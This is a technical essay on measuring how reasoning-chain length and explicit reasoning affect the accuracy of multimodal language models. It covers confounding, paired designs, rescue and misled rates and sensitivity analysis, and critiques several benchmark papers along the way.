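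The estimate is valid only if the setting or instruction affects accuracy through length alone. This assumption, called the exclusion restriction, is the weak point of most of these experiments. Suppose the long group's prompt asks the model to check the picture twice, and this adds 2 points of accuracy beyond what the same number of other tokens would add. If the long group writes 1,000 more tokens and the true effect of length is 1 point per 1,000 tokens, the estimate is 3 points per 1,000 tokens, triple the true effect. The error grows as the difference in length shrinks. If the same instruction added only 100 tokens, the direct effect of 2 points would add 20 points per 1,000 tokens to the estimate.

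Random assignment cannot guarantee this condition, and adding more questions does not help. A partial check is to lengthen the chains in two or three different ways, such as a higher budget, a general request for detail and a request to check the picture, and see whether the ratios agree. If they don't, at least one method affects accuracy through something other than length, or the methods lengthen the chains on different questions. Even if the ratios agree, the methods could all share the same fault, though that is less likely when they are this different.

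The ratio also gives more weight to questions where high effort adds more tokens. In the made-up experiment, it added 200 tokens to the easy questions and 1,800 to the hard ones, so the hard questions account for 90% of the weight. The effect is 2.8 points per 1,000 tokens on hard questions and 5 on easy ones, so the overall result of 3 mostly reflects the effect on hard questions. If the higher setting shortens the reasoning on some questions, those questions get negative weight and the average becomes hard to interpret.

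The plain difference of 3 points is usually more useful for choosing an effort level, and it doesn't require the exclusion restriction. The ratio matters for claims about length itself.

### How a best length can arise

Like a single correlation, the ratio from two assigned groups can miss a peak in accuracy at a middle length, but an experiment with three or more length settings can show one.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When More Is Less*, explain the effect of reasoning length on accuracy as a balance between two kinds of error. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier to get right, but each step also adds a small extra risk of a mistake, and these risks accumulate. On this account, accuracy is highest at an intermediate number of steps. The researchers tested this with small text models trained on arithmetic, where they could set how many operations each step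 handled. The best number of steps was higher for harder problems and lower for more capable models.

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this works. A problem needs $T$ operations, and the model splits them evenly over $N$ steps. A step fails with probability

$$p = \sigma + c\left(\frac{T}{N}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the fixed risk of any step and $c$ shows how badly the model copes with several operations at once. The answer is right if no step fails, which has probability $(1-p)^N$. With $T = 20$, $\sigma = 0.01$ and $c = 0.0025$:

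| Steps | Operations per step | Chance that a step fails | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 26% | 55% |
| 5 | 4 | 5% | 77% |
| 10 | 2 | 2% | 82% |
| 20 | 1 | 1.25% | 78% |

The best number of steps is approximately

$$N^{*} = T\sqrt{c/\sigma}$$

which is 10 here. A problem with 40 operations needs 20 steps, and a better model, with a quarter of the value of $c$, needs only 5 for the original problem. An experiment that compared 5 steps with 20 would find 77% and 78% and might conclude that length doesn't matter.

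The account concerns text, but it extends fairly naturally to pictures. If a model misreads the picture a fifth of the time before it starts to reason, and never recovers, every accuracy in the table falls by a fifth while the best length stays at 10 steps. Visual forgetting would instead make later steps more error-prone than earlier ones, so the best chain would be shorter.

A true best length also may not appear as a peak in an ordinary length curve. Suppose a model always chooses the ideal number of steps. It writes 10 steps for problems with 20 operations and gets 82% right, and 20 steps for problems with 40 operations and gets 67% right. Its length curve falls by 15 points even though no chain is too long. Cutting the 20-step chains to 10 because of this decline would lower accuracy on the harder problems from 67% to 60%.

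## Comparing explicit reasoning with direct answers

A length curve includes only answers the model gave after explicit reasoning, so it cannot show how much reasoning changes accuracy. Measuring that effect also requires the model's direct answers to the same questions, even if the curve has been corrected for difficulty, truncation or task mix.

The table shows a curve that falls from 75% to 43%, with two made-up sets of direct answers that would both be compatible with it:

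| Group | With a chain | Weaker direct answers | Reasoning effect | Stronger direct answers | Reasoning effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 75% | 70% | +5 | 80% | −5 |
| Q2 | 67% | 60% | +7 | 72% | −5 |
| Q3 | 59% | 48% | +11 | 64% | −5 |
| Q4 | 51% | 36% | +15 | 56% | −5 |
| Q5 | 43% | 21% | +22 | 48% | −5 |
| All | 59% | 47% | +12 | 64% | −5 |

If the direct answers are weak, reasoning raises accuracy by 12 points on average, and by the most in Q5. Turning reasoning off for the Q5 questions because the curve is lowest there would lower accuracy on them by 22 points. If the direct answers are strong, reasoning lowers accuracy by 5 points in every group. The curve alone shows only that the average effect lies between −41 points (every direct answer right) and +59 points (every direct answer wrong).

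Some logs contain direct answers because some models skip the reasoning chain on some questions. But those are probably the easier questions, and the log has no reasoning chains for the same questions to compare the direct answers with.

### Rescued and misled answers

The solution is a paired design, in which the model answers every question twice, once with a chain and once directly. Suppose it does this for 1,000 questions:

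| | Right with a chain | Wrong with a chain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right directly | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong directly | 140 | 260 | 400 |

Of the 400 questions the model got wrong directly, it got 140 right with a chain, which is a rescue rate of 35%. Of the 600 it got right directly, it got 60 wrong with a chain, which is a misled rate of 10%. If $w$ is the share of wrong direct answers, $r$ the rescue rate and $m$ the misled rate, then

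$$\text{net gain} = w\,r - (1-w)\,m = 0.4 \times 0.35 - 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.08$$

Accuracy rises by 8 points, from 60% to 68%.

The same two rates can lower accuracy on an easier test. If 90% of direct answers are right, the net change is 0.1 × 0.35 − 0.9 × 0.10, or −5.5 points. Reasoning breaks even when direct accuracy is about 78%. In practice the rates will also change with difficulty, but this arithmetic is one reason reasoning can look useful on hard tests and harmful on easy ones.

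Rescue and misled rates are easy to overinterpret, because answers also change by chance. Suppose the researcher runs the direct mode a second time, and it corrects 15% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. The net change is zero, as expected. But the misled rate is the same 10% as in the run with chains, so there would be no evidence that the chains misled the model. The net gain doesn't have this problem, because the chance changes cancel on average. Researchers who want to interpret the two rates separately should also report them for a repeated direct run.

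As with effort settings, testing both modes on the same questions narrows the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy. Here the margin is about ±2.7 percentage points, compared with ±4.2 for two separate sets of 1,000 questions.

### What else differs between the two sets of answers

Published comparisons of reasoning with direct answers have three different designs:

| Comparison | What differs besides the chain |
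|---|---|
| One model, switched between modes | The prompt or setting |
| Separate instruct and thinking models | Everything in their training that differs |
| Models trained with and without reasoning | What each model learned during that training |

Only comparing the same model with explicit reasoning on and off comes close to isolating the effect of the reasoning chain. Even then, the developer may have trained one mode more thoroughly than the other. A model that has rarely practised answering directly could do badly at it, which would make the effect of reasoning look larger than it is.

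### Switching one model between modes

The broadest evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, whose notation for the two modes appeared at the start. They tested 22 models on 12 kinds of task. For the 14 non-reasoning models, they changed only the prompt, asking either for reasoning first or for the answer alone. They also compared reasoning models with the models those were built from. The table gives the average change from the prompt, in percentage points, and the difference between Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash:

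| Task | Chain prompt minus direct prompt | Flash Thinking minus Flash |
|---|---|---|
| General evaluation | +0.5 | +2.4 |
| Reading text in images | +0.8 | −2.0 |
| Locating objects | −4.6 | −1.3 |
| Resisting hallucination | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| Knowledge questions | −3.3 | +10.5 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 | +8.5 |
| Mathematics | +6.1 | +18.0 |
| Science | +2.9 | +10.5 |
| Logic | +1.9 | +8.8 |
| Algorithmic puzzles | +0.2 | +24.7 |
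| Spatial reasoning | +0.6 | −8.3 |
| Several images | +4.9 | +3.7 |
| Average | +0.5 | +6.3 |

The prompt raised accuracy by only half a point on average, with a gain of 6 points in mathematics but losses of almost 5 in counting and locating objects. In mathematics, science and questions with several images, nearly all the models gained. On logic and algorithmic puzzles, larger models tended to gain and smaller ones often lost. Jin and colleagues suggest that the extra steps are unnecessary or distracting in tasks that mainly require looking, which seems plausible.

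On counting and knowledge questions, the two columns have opposite signs. Flash Thinking may reason better than a non-reasoning model that follows a prompt, but its extra training could also have improved its counting directly. The five open reasoning models did no better overall than the models they came from, with average changes from −2.3 to +1.6 points. These are older models, so the design is more useful today than the individual figures.

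#### Astronomical alerts

*AstroAlertBench* tests newer models on 1,500 alerts from a telescope survey, 300 from each of five classes. The models classify each alert using three small images and a list of measurements. Thinking raised accuracy by 11.7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 9.3 for Qwen3.5-397B and 7.4 for GPT-5.4. Each difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is probably too large because the calculation treats the runs with and without thinking as if they covered different alerts.

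The paper's accuracies by class show where these gains come from. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Class | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernova | +4.3 | −38.7 | +24.3 |
| Active galactic nucleus | +1.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| Variable star | −4.7 | −3.7 | +3.0 |
| Asteroid | +54.0 | +63.7 | −5.3 |
| False alarm | +3.7 | +22.3 | +14.7 |
| All classes | +11.7 | +9.3 | +7.4 |

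Nearly all of Claude's gain comes from asteroids, which it almost never recognized without thinking. Qwen gained even more on asteroids but lost 39 points on supernovae. The test weights the classes equally, but real alerts are highly unbalanced across classes, so the same per-class changes could have a very different net effect at an observatory.

The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, appears to lose 13.9 points with thinking. But its thinking runs often hit the output limit, and only 317 of the 1,500 answers were readable. The class accuracies seem to count only readable answers. Their average over the five classes is 24.1% with thinking and 24.5% without, so the reported loss seems to come mainly from unfinished answers. For Qwen3.5-35B, the same calculation gives a gain of about 14 points from thinking, compared with the reported 1.2. Both recalculated figures are uncertain because the alerts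 with readable answers may be easier than the rest, but they weaken the paper's conclusion that the benefit of thinking depends strongly on model size.

Even the runs without thinking include some reasoning, because the required format puts a written rationale before the classification. In that rationale, every model explains the evidence and weighs an alternative. The gains therefore measure the effect of adding a thinking stage to a response that already has a rationale, rather than to a direct answer.

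#### Abstract puzzles

*STEMBIND* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found losses from thinking, whereas *AstroAlertBench* found gains. It tested ten models with and without thinking on 2,298 abstract visual puzzles, with separate questions about what each picture contains, which rule governs it and which option completes it. Thinking slightly improved perception in nine of the ten models, but lowered accuracy on the rule and on the full puzzle in all ten. Losses on the full puzzle ranged from 3.9 points for grok-4.2-beta to 9.1 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 4.0 points and GPT-5.4 lost 4.6, although both gained from thinking on the astronomical alerts in *AstroAlertBench*.

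Truncation explains little of this. The limit was 32,768 tokens in both modes, no model reached it on more than 5.4% of items, and leaving those items out did not change the pattern.

A bigger problem is that the "direct" answers average between 350 and 610 tokens. The models could write freely before giving their final choice, and evidently did. The thinking runs used 10 to 25 times as many tokens, so the experiment mostly compares short written reasoning with very long reasoning. The result is closer to an effect of length than of reasoning. The models might do much worse if they had to reply with a single letter.

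He and colleagues labelled the first decisive error in each answer to 180 of the puzzles. The labellers did not know which mode had produced an answer, though its length must often have revealed the mode. The error that increased most was "correspondence drift", in which the model gives the right rule but applies it to the wrong part of the puzzle. It rose from 13.8 to 22.4 per 100 answers, while perception errors fell from 9.0 to 6.8.

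Drift was also more common in longer chains, at 15.1 per 100 answers in the shortest third, 21.8 in the middle third and 30.4 in the longest. This comparison has the same weaknesses as a curve of accuracy against length. The longest third may contain the hardest puzzles. It probably also contains more answers from the smaller Qwen models, which wrote about twice as much as GPT-5.4 and lost more accuracy. The paper compares the thirds with the direct-answer rate of 13.8, but that rate covers all 180 puzzles. The published figures don't include the direct-answer rate for the puzzles in the longest third. If it were 25 per 100, thinking would have added only about 5 errors per 100 answers there.

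### Separately trained instruct and thinking models

Many open models come as two sets of weights, one for direct answers and one for reasoning. *When to Think and When to Look* compares such pairs for Qwen3-VL, which has separate Instruct and Thinking models. For InternVL3.5, which can switch modes, it compares the same weights with and without a reasoning prompt. Each of the ten variants, drawn from eight sets of weights, answered every question in the validation set of MMMU, the college-level exam, ten times.

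The thinking variants scored higher than the instruct variants at every size in both families, with the largest gains among the smaller models. The output limits were generous, at 16,384 tokens for instruct and 32,768 for thinking, and the main conclusions held when the researchers cut the thinking limit to 16,384. Separate training can't fully explain the gain, because it also appears in InternVL3.5.

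The advantage varied by subject. Thinking tended to help in physics, mathematics and engineering, though InternVL3.5-8B did worse with it in some science and business subjects. In literature, history, art and music, the 8B and 32B instruct models often did as well or better. The 32B thinking model failed all ten times on one question that the instruct model answered correctly with a single token.

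The paper also reports how often at least one of the ten answers was right. This measure is much less informative on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options would give at least one right answer in ten tries 94% of the time. Average accuracy over the ten runs is a better basis for comparing modes.

#### Indoor videos

In *From Where Things Are to What They Are For*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four pairs of Qwen3-VL models, each including a separate thinking model, on 1,555 questions about where objects are in indoor videos and how people use them. The thinking model scored between 0.6 and 3.1 points lower in every pair, although the paper's text describes the thinking models' results as marginal improvements.

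The losses come mainly from two of the six tasks, one on operating a device and the other on fixing one. On the other four tasks, the average scores of the thinking and instruct models differ by less than a point in each pair. The problem may therefore be the thinking models' knowledge of devices rather than their reasoning about the videos.

For three of the pairs, the researchers also looked at questions that the instruct model got right and the thinking model got wrong. On these, the chains were longer than the thinking model's overall average:

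| Model size | Chain length on lost questions, relative to average |
|---|---|
| 235B | 1.41 times |
| 32B | 1.12 times |
| 8B | 1.22 times |

Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that excessive reasoning leads to "semantic drift". But the overall average includes many easy questions that both models got right, and chains on those are probably short. The analysis lacks a comparison with rescued questions, which the instruct model got wrong and the thinking model got right. If those chains are also 1.4 times the average length, long chains occur on questions where the two models disagree, whichever model is right. If they are much shorter, semantic drift becomes a more convincing explanation.

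#### A concise model and a verbose one

Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared models from different developers in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*. They work at DatologyAI and were testing the company's method of selecting training data. Their 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 32 tokens per response and 69.1% accuracy. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 1,284 tokens and 70.4%, or about 40 times as many tokens for 1.3 percentage points more accuracy.

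They also calculated rescue and misled rates between the two models. In each of eight groups of tasks, Qwen was right on more than a quarter of the questions that the concise model missed. But the concise model was ahead by at least 2 points in four groups, while Qwen was ahead by that much in only one. By the identity above, a low misled rate can outweigh a high rescue rate when most of the concise model's answers are right.

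The labels are misleading here, though, because the comparison changes the model as well as the reasoning. On a test of pointing at objects, Qwen got wrong 73.4% of the questions that the concise model got right. The paper says that reasoning models "appear to talk themselves out of correct coordinates". But the correct coordinates came from the concise model, and Qwen may never have had them. Running Qwen with its reasoning switched off would settle whether its reasoning led it away from the right answers.

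The claim that reasoning becomes less useful in larger models has a similar weakness. Qwen beat the concise model in four task groups at 2 billion parameters and in one at 4 billion. But the smaller Qwen model generated only 169 tokens on average, so reasoning length changed along with model size.

The study's main accuracy result is a gain of 17.55 points (95% interval 13.3 to 21.8) from curated training data, controlling for answer length. The estimate comes from a regression that predicts whether an answer is correct from its length, the benchmark, the model's size and whether the model was trained on the curated data. Neither model in the pairs compared reasons at length, so the figure does not estimate the effect of reasoning.

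Controlling for length would not isolate the effect of reasoning. The concise 4B model's median response was 3 tokens and Qwen's was 626, and only 2.2% of Qwen's responses fell within the concise model's usual range of lengths. The researchers rightly left this pair out of the length-controlled comparison. Even with more overlap, a regression that holds length fixed would remove part of the reasoning effect, because writing a chain of reasoning makes the response longer.

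#### Predicting when reasoning will help

*Does Reasoning Improve Seeing?* labels each question by whether reasoning improves accuracy over a direct answer, then tries to predict that label from the internal state of InternVL and Qwen3-VL models. The signal for the label was clearer in the thinking models than in the instruct models.

In the example with 1,000 questions, a perfect signal for when to reason would select the chain's answer to the 140 rescued questions and the direct answer to the 60 misled ones. Accuracy would be 74%, compared with 68% for reasoning every time. Part of that gain cannot be achieved, because some answers change by chance and no signal could predict them. If the labels for Qwen3-VL come from its separate Instruct and Thinking models, they also include the effects of training.

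The paper reports an accuracy gain of up to 5.3% from strengthening or weakening certain attention heads, components that control how the model combines information. This gain is not an estimate of how explicit reasoning affects accuracy.

### Training without reasoning

A model that learns to answer directly may do better than one that learns to reason first, but this doesn't show that chains lower accuracy. *To Think or Not To Think* by Li, Zhong and colleagues (not the text-model paper of the same name discussed earlier) trained Qwen2-VL models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. One version had to write its reasoning first and another had to give only the answer. These are the accuracies on four tests:

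| Test | 2B, with reasoning | 2B, without | 7B, with reasoning | 7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (counting, positions, depth) | 70.4% | 76.8% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| PuzzleVQA (visual patterns) | 52.5% | 70.9% | 66.6% | 80.7% |
| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | 44.9% | 48.8% | 64.6% | 59.1% |
| MathVision (competition problems) | 16.5% | 13.5% | 21.7% | 18.1% |

Training without reasoning gave much better results on the puzzles at both model sizes. On MathVista, it helped the smaller model but hurt the larger one. It was also faster, taking 139 minutes instead of 599 with reasoning for the smaller model on the spatial task.

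The researchers then separated the two possible causes. They took the model trained with reasoning and made it answer directly, by inserting an empty reasoning section. If $A$ is accuracy, the gap between the two trained models splits into

$$A_{\text{direct-trained, direct}} - A_{\text{chain-trained, chain}} = \underbrace{\left(A_{\text{direct-trained, direct}} - A_{\text{chain-trained, direct}}\right)}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{\left(A_{\text{chain-trained, direct}} - A_{\text{chain-trained, chain}}\right)}_{\text{chain}}$$

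Only the last bracketed term measures the chain's effect, and it equals the reasoning effect with its sign reversed. On CVBench and the puzzles, skipping the chain improved the reasoning-trained model's accuracy, but it was still much less accurate than the model trained to answer directly. The chain therefore lowered accuracy, but by much less than the full gap between the two models. This split is approximate because a model trained to reason has had little practice answering after an empty reasoning section.

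Li, Zhong and colleagues also found responses in which the final answer differed from the one reached in the reasoning. In these cases the final answer was right much more often than the one in the reasoning. The models were evidently using information other than the conclusion they had written down.

### Direct answers can involve unwritten reasoning

A direct answer has no written chain, but the model still does a great deal of computation before it produces the first token, and some of this can amount to reasoning. The reasoning effect therefore compares writing a chain with not writing one, and an effect of zero would not mean that the model answered without reasoning.

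Models may also differ in how much unwritten reasoning they do. If a newer model can work out more before its first token, its reasoning effect on the same test could be smaller because its direct answers have improved, even if its written chains are as good as before. Estimates from older models may therefore not apply to newer ones.

Researchers can do more about written reasoning that appears in direct answers, such as the rationales about astronomical alerts and the several hundred tokens per puzzle. They can ask for the answer in the first few tokens and report how much text came before it.

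### A repaired quintile analysis

Adding direct answers makes length quintiles useful for studying the reasoning effect. The procedure is:

1. Run the model with reasoning on every question and record the length of each chain.
2. Sort the questions into five equal groups by that length, and set the results of this run aside.
3. Run the model again on every question, once with reasoning and once directly.
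4. In each group, subtract direct accuracy from accuracy with reasoning, using only the new runs.

If $n_g$ is the number of questions in group $g$, the estimate for that group is

$$\hat{\Delta}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\left[Y_i^{\text{new}}(\text{chain}) - Y_i^{\text{new}}(\text{direct})\right]$$

Direct answers have no reasoning length, so each one goes into its question's group. Hard questions may still collect in Q5, but they lower the accuracy of both modes there, and subtracting one accuracy from the other compares the modes on the same questions.

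The comparison needs a new run with reasoning, even though the first run already has a chain and an answer for every question, because a chain's length is related to whether that particular chain went wrong. Suppose 1,000 questions are equally hard, and on any run the model makes an early mistake on a random fifth of them. The chains with early mistakes become the longest, and 30% of them end in a right answer, compared with 80% of the others. Overall accuracy is 70% with reasoning and 60% with direct answers.

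| Group | Chain accuracy, sorting run | Apparent effect | Chain accuracy, new run | Effect from new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 to Q4 (each) | 80% | +20 | 70% | +10 |
| Q5 | 30% | −30 | 70% | +10 |

Reasoning raises accuracy by 10 points in every group, but using the same run to sort the questions and to measure accuracy makes it look very helpful on four fifths of them and very harmful on the rest. All the chains in Q5 had gone wrong by chance, and on a new run the same questions do no worse than any others. The mistake is hard to notice because it distorts only the pattern across the groups, and the average gain is 10 points either way.

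The new run needs some randomness, or it would largely repeat the first one's mistakes.

One sorting run gives only a rough estimate of how much a model usually writes on a question. Some questions fall in Q5 only because that run produced an unusually long chain, which makes the groups more alike than they should be. Averaging lengths over several sorting runs reduces this problem. Questions whose chains were cut off by the length limit should stay in their group. If the aim is to measure what a user would get under that limit, unfinished answers in the new runs should count as wrong.

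With 1,000 questions and one new run per mode, each group has 200 pairs. If a fifth of the answers change between modes, the 95% margin is about 6 points either way for a group's effect and almost 9 for the difference between two groups. The rise from +5 in Q1 to +22 in Q5 at the start of this section would exceed that second margin, but a rise from +5 to +11 would not. More runs per question narrow the margins somewhat, and more questions narrow them further.

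The data from *When to Think and When to Look* would already allow this analysis. Each variant answered every question ten times, so one thinking run could be used to sort the questions and the other nine to measure accuracy. The comparison would be cleanest with InternVL3.5, since its two modes share the same weights.

An effect of +22 in Q5 would mean that reasoning helps most on the questions where this model tends to write a lot. The comparison doesn't vary the length of the chains, so it can't show whether longer chains would help more on those questions.

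## When a binned analysis supports the claim that reasoning helps

The three claims about length and accuracy need different evidence, so how useful a binned analysis is depends on which claim a researcher wants to support.

### Conditions for each claim

| Claim | What it needs | Are length groups from one run enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: length helps to tell right answers from wrong ones | Fresh answers of the same kind (same model, settings and mix of questions) | Yes, with a second set of answers as a check |
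| Length effect: longer reasoning changes accuracy | Comparable questions in every group; no cause of length that also affects correctness; enough short and long answers to comparable questions; no truncation | Rarely |
| Reasoning effect: a chain changes accuracy | Direct answers from the same model to the same questions, as well as answers with a chain | No |

A binned analysis can most easily support the claim that reasoning length predicts accuracy. For example, a company can use one set of answers to choose a length threshold for deciding which answers get human review, then test the threshold on another set. It has to test the threshold again if its customers start sending different kinds of pictures.

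The conditions for inferring a length effect are close to exchangeability, positivity and consistency, the three standard assumptions in *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference*. Here, exchangeability means that the questions in Q1 and Q5 would have had the same accuracy if their chains had been equally long. Comparing answers to the same question, as *To Think or Not to Think* does, removes differences between questions, but early mistakes could still confound the comparison.

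Positivity means that every kind of question had some chance of getting a short chain and some of getting a long one. If a model always writes more than 2,000 tokens about circuit diagrams, its log has no short chains about them, and reweighting cannot create any. Consistency is the earlier requirement that a treatment have only one version, so "longer" has to mean one specific change.

A researcher can count how many answers were truncated and how many short and long answers each kind of question received. It is harder to show that there is no hidden common cause. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that assumptions like this one typically cannot be fully tested with statistics and need support from theory or other evidence.

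The reasoning effect doesn't require comparable questions across groups, because the repaired quintile design compares each question with itself.

### The argument from a rising curve

A binned analysis arguably supports a stronger conclusion when accuracy rises with length. Harder questions normally lead to both longer reasoning and more wrong answers, which lowers accuracy at longer lengths. If accuracy rises anyway, longer reasoning must be helping by enough to outweigh that effect.

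The argument has a formal version in economics. In *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, Manski and Pepper (2008) describe an assumption called monotone treatment selection. Applied to schooling, it means that if everyone had the same amount of schooling, whatever that amount, the people who actually stay in school longer would earn at least as much on average as those who leave earlier. The raw wage gap then overstates the effect of schooling.

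For reasoning length, the assumption has to run the other way. Let $Y(\ell)$ be the result with a chain of length $\ell$, and let $s$ and $l$ be the typical lengths in Q1 and Q5. If the questions in Q5 are at least as hard as those in Q1 at any given length, then

$$E[Y(\ell) \mid Q5] \le E[Y(\ell) \mid Q1]$$

and the effect of lengthening the chains in Q1 is

$$E[Y(l) \mid Q1] - E[Y(s) \mid Q1] \;\ge\; E[Y(l) \mid Q5] - E[Y(s) \mid Q1] = p_5 - p_1$$

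where $p_1$ and $p_5$ are the accuracies of the two groups. If accuracy rises from 55% to 67%, the length effect on the Q1 questions is therefore at least 12 points, and the same reasoning gives the same minimum for Q5. A falling curve is much less informative. If accuracy falls by 32 points, the length effect is at least −32 points, which could mean harm, no effect or a benefit.

The inference is sound only if the questions in Q5 are at least as hard as those in Q1. It can fail if a shift in task mix raises accuracy with length, as in the example with mathematics and counting. It can also fail if refusals, unreadable replies, or a model's giving up early on its hardest questions lower accuracy in Q1.

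Questions that look easier than they are can also make accuracy rise with reasoning length. *ThinknCheck* trained a small text model to judge whether a document supports a claim, and sorted its answers into ten equal groups by reasoning length. Accuracy was highest in the middle groups. In the shortest groups, the model answered "yes" too often, apparently because the claim and the document shared words. Such misleading overlap may both shorten the reasoning and cause the error. Accuracy would then rise from the shortest groups to the middle ones even if longer reasoning would have led to the same mistake. Longer reasoning might instead have caught the mistake, and the grouped results are consistent with either explanation.

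Causal diagrams, which draw arrows from causes to effects, show why one such factor is enough to weaken the argument. Difficulty has a positive arrow to length and a negative one to accuracy, so it tilts the curve downward. Misleading overlap has negative arrows to both, so it tilts the curve upward. Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020), in *Causal Diagrams*, note that signed arrows give the direction of the bias only in certain cases. When two factors have opposing effects, the direction depends on the sizes of those effects.

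If the questions in Q5 are harder, the model should also do worse on them when it answers directly. Direct accuracy of 60% in Q5 and 45% in Q1 would make that assumption hard to defend. This test is only partial, because a question can be hard to answer directly but easy to work out in writing.

Even if longer reasoning chains do raise accuracy, a model may still do better by answering directly. It could get 55% of questions right with short chains, 67% with long ones and 70% with none. In *MMR-Life*, accuracy tended to rise with reasoning length across models, but models without a thinking mode did worse on inductive questions with a chain than without one.

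### How large a hidden factor would have to be

A sensitivity check measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to produce the observed rise. VanderWeele and Arah (2011), in *Unmeasured Confounding for General Outcomes, Treatments, and Confounders*, derive a simple formula for a factor that is either present or absent:

$$\text{bias} = \delta\gamma$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference in the factor's share between the two groups, and $\gamma$ is the factor's effect on the outcome. If the share of questions with some feature is 30 percentage points higher in Q5 than in Q1, and the feature raises accuracy by 40 points, the bias is 0.30 × 40 = 12 points. This would fully explain a 12-point rise in accuracy, even if length had no effect.

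Other combinations would do the same:

| Difference the factor makes to accuracy | Shift in its share that explains a 12-point rise |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 60 points |
| 30 points | 40 points |
| 40 points | 30 points |
| 60 points | 20 points |

Multimodal tests contain factors this strong. GPT-5's accuracy on deductive and spatial questions in *MMR-Life* differs by about 63 points, so a 19-point shift in the question mix from spatial to deductive would be enough.

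The confidence interval moves by the same amount as the estimate. With 200 answers per group, the 12-point rise has an interval of roughly 2 to 22 points, and the factor above would move it to −10 to 10. A much weaker factor would also make the result inconclusive. If the feature's share rises by 5 points, the bias is 2 points and the interval reaches zero.

VanderWeele and Arah apply the formula to a study of heart patients in which surgery relieved symptoms 31 percentage points more often than drugs did. To explain away this difference, a hidden factor would have to be 60 points more common among the surgical patients and raise the relief rate by about 52 points. They consider such a strong factor unlikely because the study had already adjusted for 74 patient characteristics. Most length curves aren't adjusted for any other factors, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

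The check also shows how strong the argument from a rising curve is. If the effects of two factors add up, so do their biases. Suppose independent labels show that the share of hard questions is 20 points higher in Q5, and that hard questions lower accuracy by 40 points. Difficulty then lowers the curve by 8 points, so a hidden factor would have to raise accuracy by 20 points instead of 12 to explain the rise. If that factor changes accuracy by 40 points, its share would have to shift by 50 points rather than 30, which is considerably less plausible.

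The simple formula assumes that the unmeasured factor has the same effect on short and long chains. VanderWeele and Arah also give general formulas without this assumption, but these require more guesses about the factor.

### VaLR and "true test-time scaling"

*Vision-aligned Latent Reasoning for Multi-modal Large Language Model* (ICML 2026) bases a strong claim on results grouped by reasoning length. Its method, VaLR, aims to prevent visual forgetting by refreshing the image information before each written step. The model does this by generating 16 latent tokens, internal vectors that never become words. Training aligns these vectors with image features from separate vision encoders, the networks that turn pictures into numbers.

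The researchers grouped answers by generated length on four benchmarks and compared VaLR with Ocean-R1 and LVR. Accuracy for Ocean-R1 and LVR peaked at intermediate lengths and then fell, while VaLR's rose steadily with length on all four benchmarks. The researchers conclude that VaLR achieves "true test-time scaling", which is a claim about giving a model more computation for the same questions.

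#### What the length groups show

VaLR's longer answers were more often right on all four benchmarks, and this is probably not chance. If length and accuracy were unrelated, three groups (the fewest that can show a peak in the middle) would come out in rising order one time in six on a single benchmark, and about once in 1,300 times on all four. Truncation lowers accuracy among the longest answers, so it cannot explain the rise either.

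The contrast with the other models is less certain. On MMVP, a test of visual details that models often miss, the paper describes Ocean-R1 as collapsing "dramatically" from 62.7% to 56.5% at 300 tokens. Even if each of these two groups held half of MMVP's 300 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points, so a drop of 6 could easily be chance.

The main problem is that the groups contain different questions. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so gives only one answer per question.

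A rising curve would support the claim that reasoning helps if VaLR wrote more on harder questions, but that is far from certain. VaLR learned from 450,000 examples of written reasoning, and in m2sv, similar training made a model's chain length nearly independent of difficulty. MathVista, one of the four benchmarks, also mixes many kinds of problems, so a shift in the mix of problems could produce a rise.

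The difference between the models' curves could have the cause Zhai and colleagues suggest for text models. If Ocean-R1 writes more on questions it is more likely to get wrong and VaLR does not, their curves would diverge even if extra length had the same effect on both. The researchers instead take the divergence as compelling evidence that the other models lose visual information as they write. That may be true, but accuracy by length group doesn't measure it. The test described earlier, in which a model judges statements about the picture late in its chain, would be more direct.

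#### What the benchmark gains show

The paper's other results are more convincing. All of these versions start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Version | VSI-Bench (space in indoor videos) | V* (visual search) | CVBench (counting, positions, depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.0% | 76.4% | 74.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.7% | 78.0% | 77.0% |
| VaLR without alignment to image features | 34.0% | 75.9% | 73.4% |
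| VaLR aligned with Qwen's own encoder | 39.6% | 81.7% | 81.6% |
| VaLR aligned with one outside encoder | 41.5% | 86.4% | 83.1% |
| VaLR aligned with three outside encoders | 52.9% | 86.9% | 87.6% |

The third row is the most useful comparison because the model there has the latent tokens but not the alignment. It does about as well as the original model, so the gains come from training the latent tokens to match image features, which is good evidence that the training method works.

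These gains are not evidence about long reasoning. VSI-Bench is a long-context test mainly because the model receives 32 video frames as input, and a long input is different from a long reasoning chain. The gains also appear on V* and CVBench, which the researchers describe as needing only moderately long reasoning. Most of the jump from 41.5% to 52.9% comes from an encoder specialized in 3D geometry; without it, the other two outside encoders together reach 41.9%.

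In one appendix experiment, the researchers varied the number of latent tokens per step from 1 to 25. Accuracy on VSI-Bench rose from 33.9% to 41.7%, with nearly all of the gain by 16 tokens. This doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning length, because the number of latent tokens is part of the training set-up, so the experiment compares differently trained models. Changing the number also changes how much image information each step can carry, while the written reasoning could stay the same length.

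#### The missing experiment

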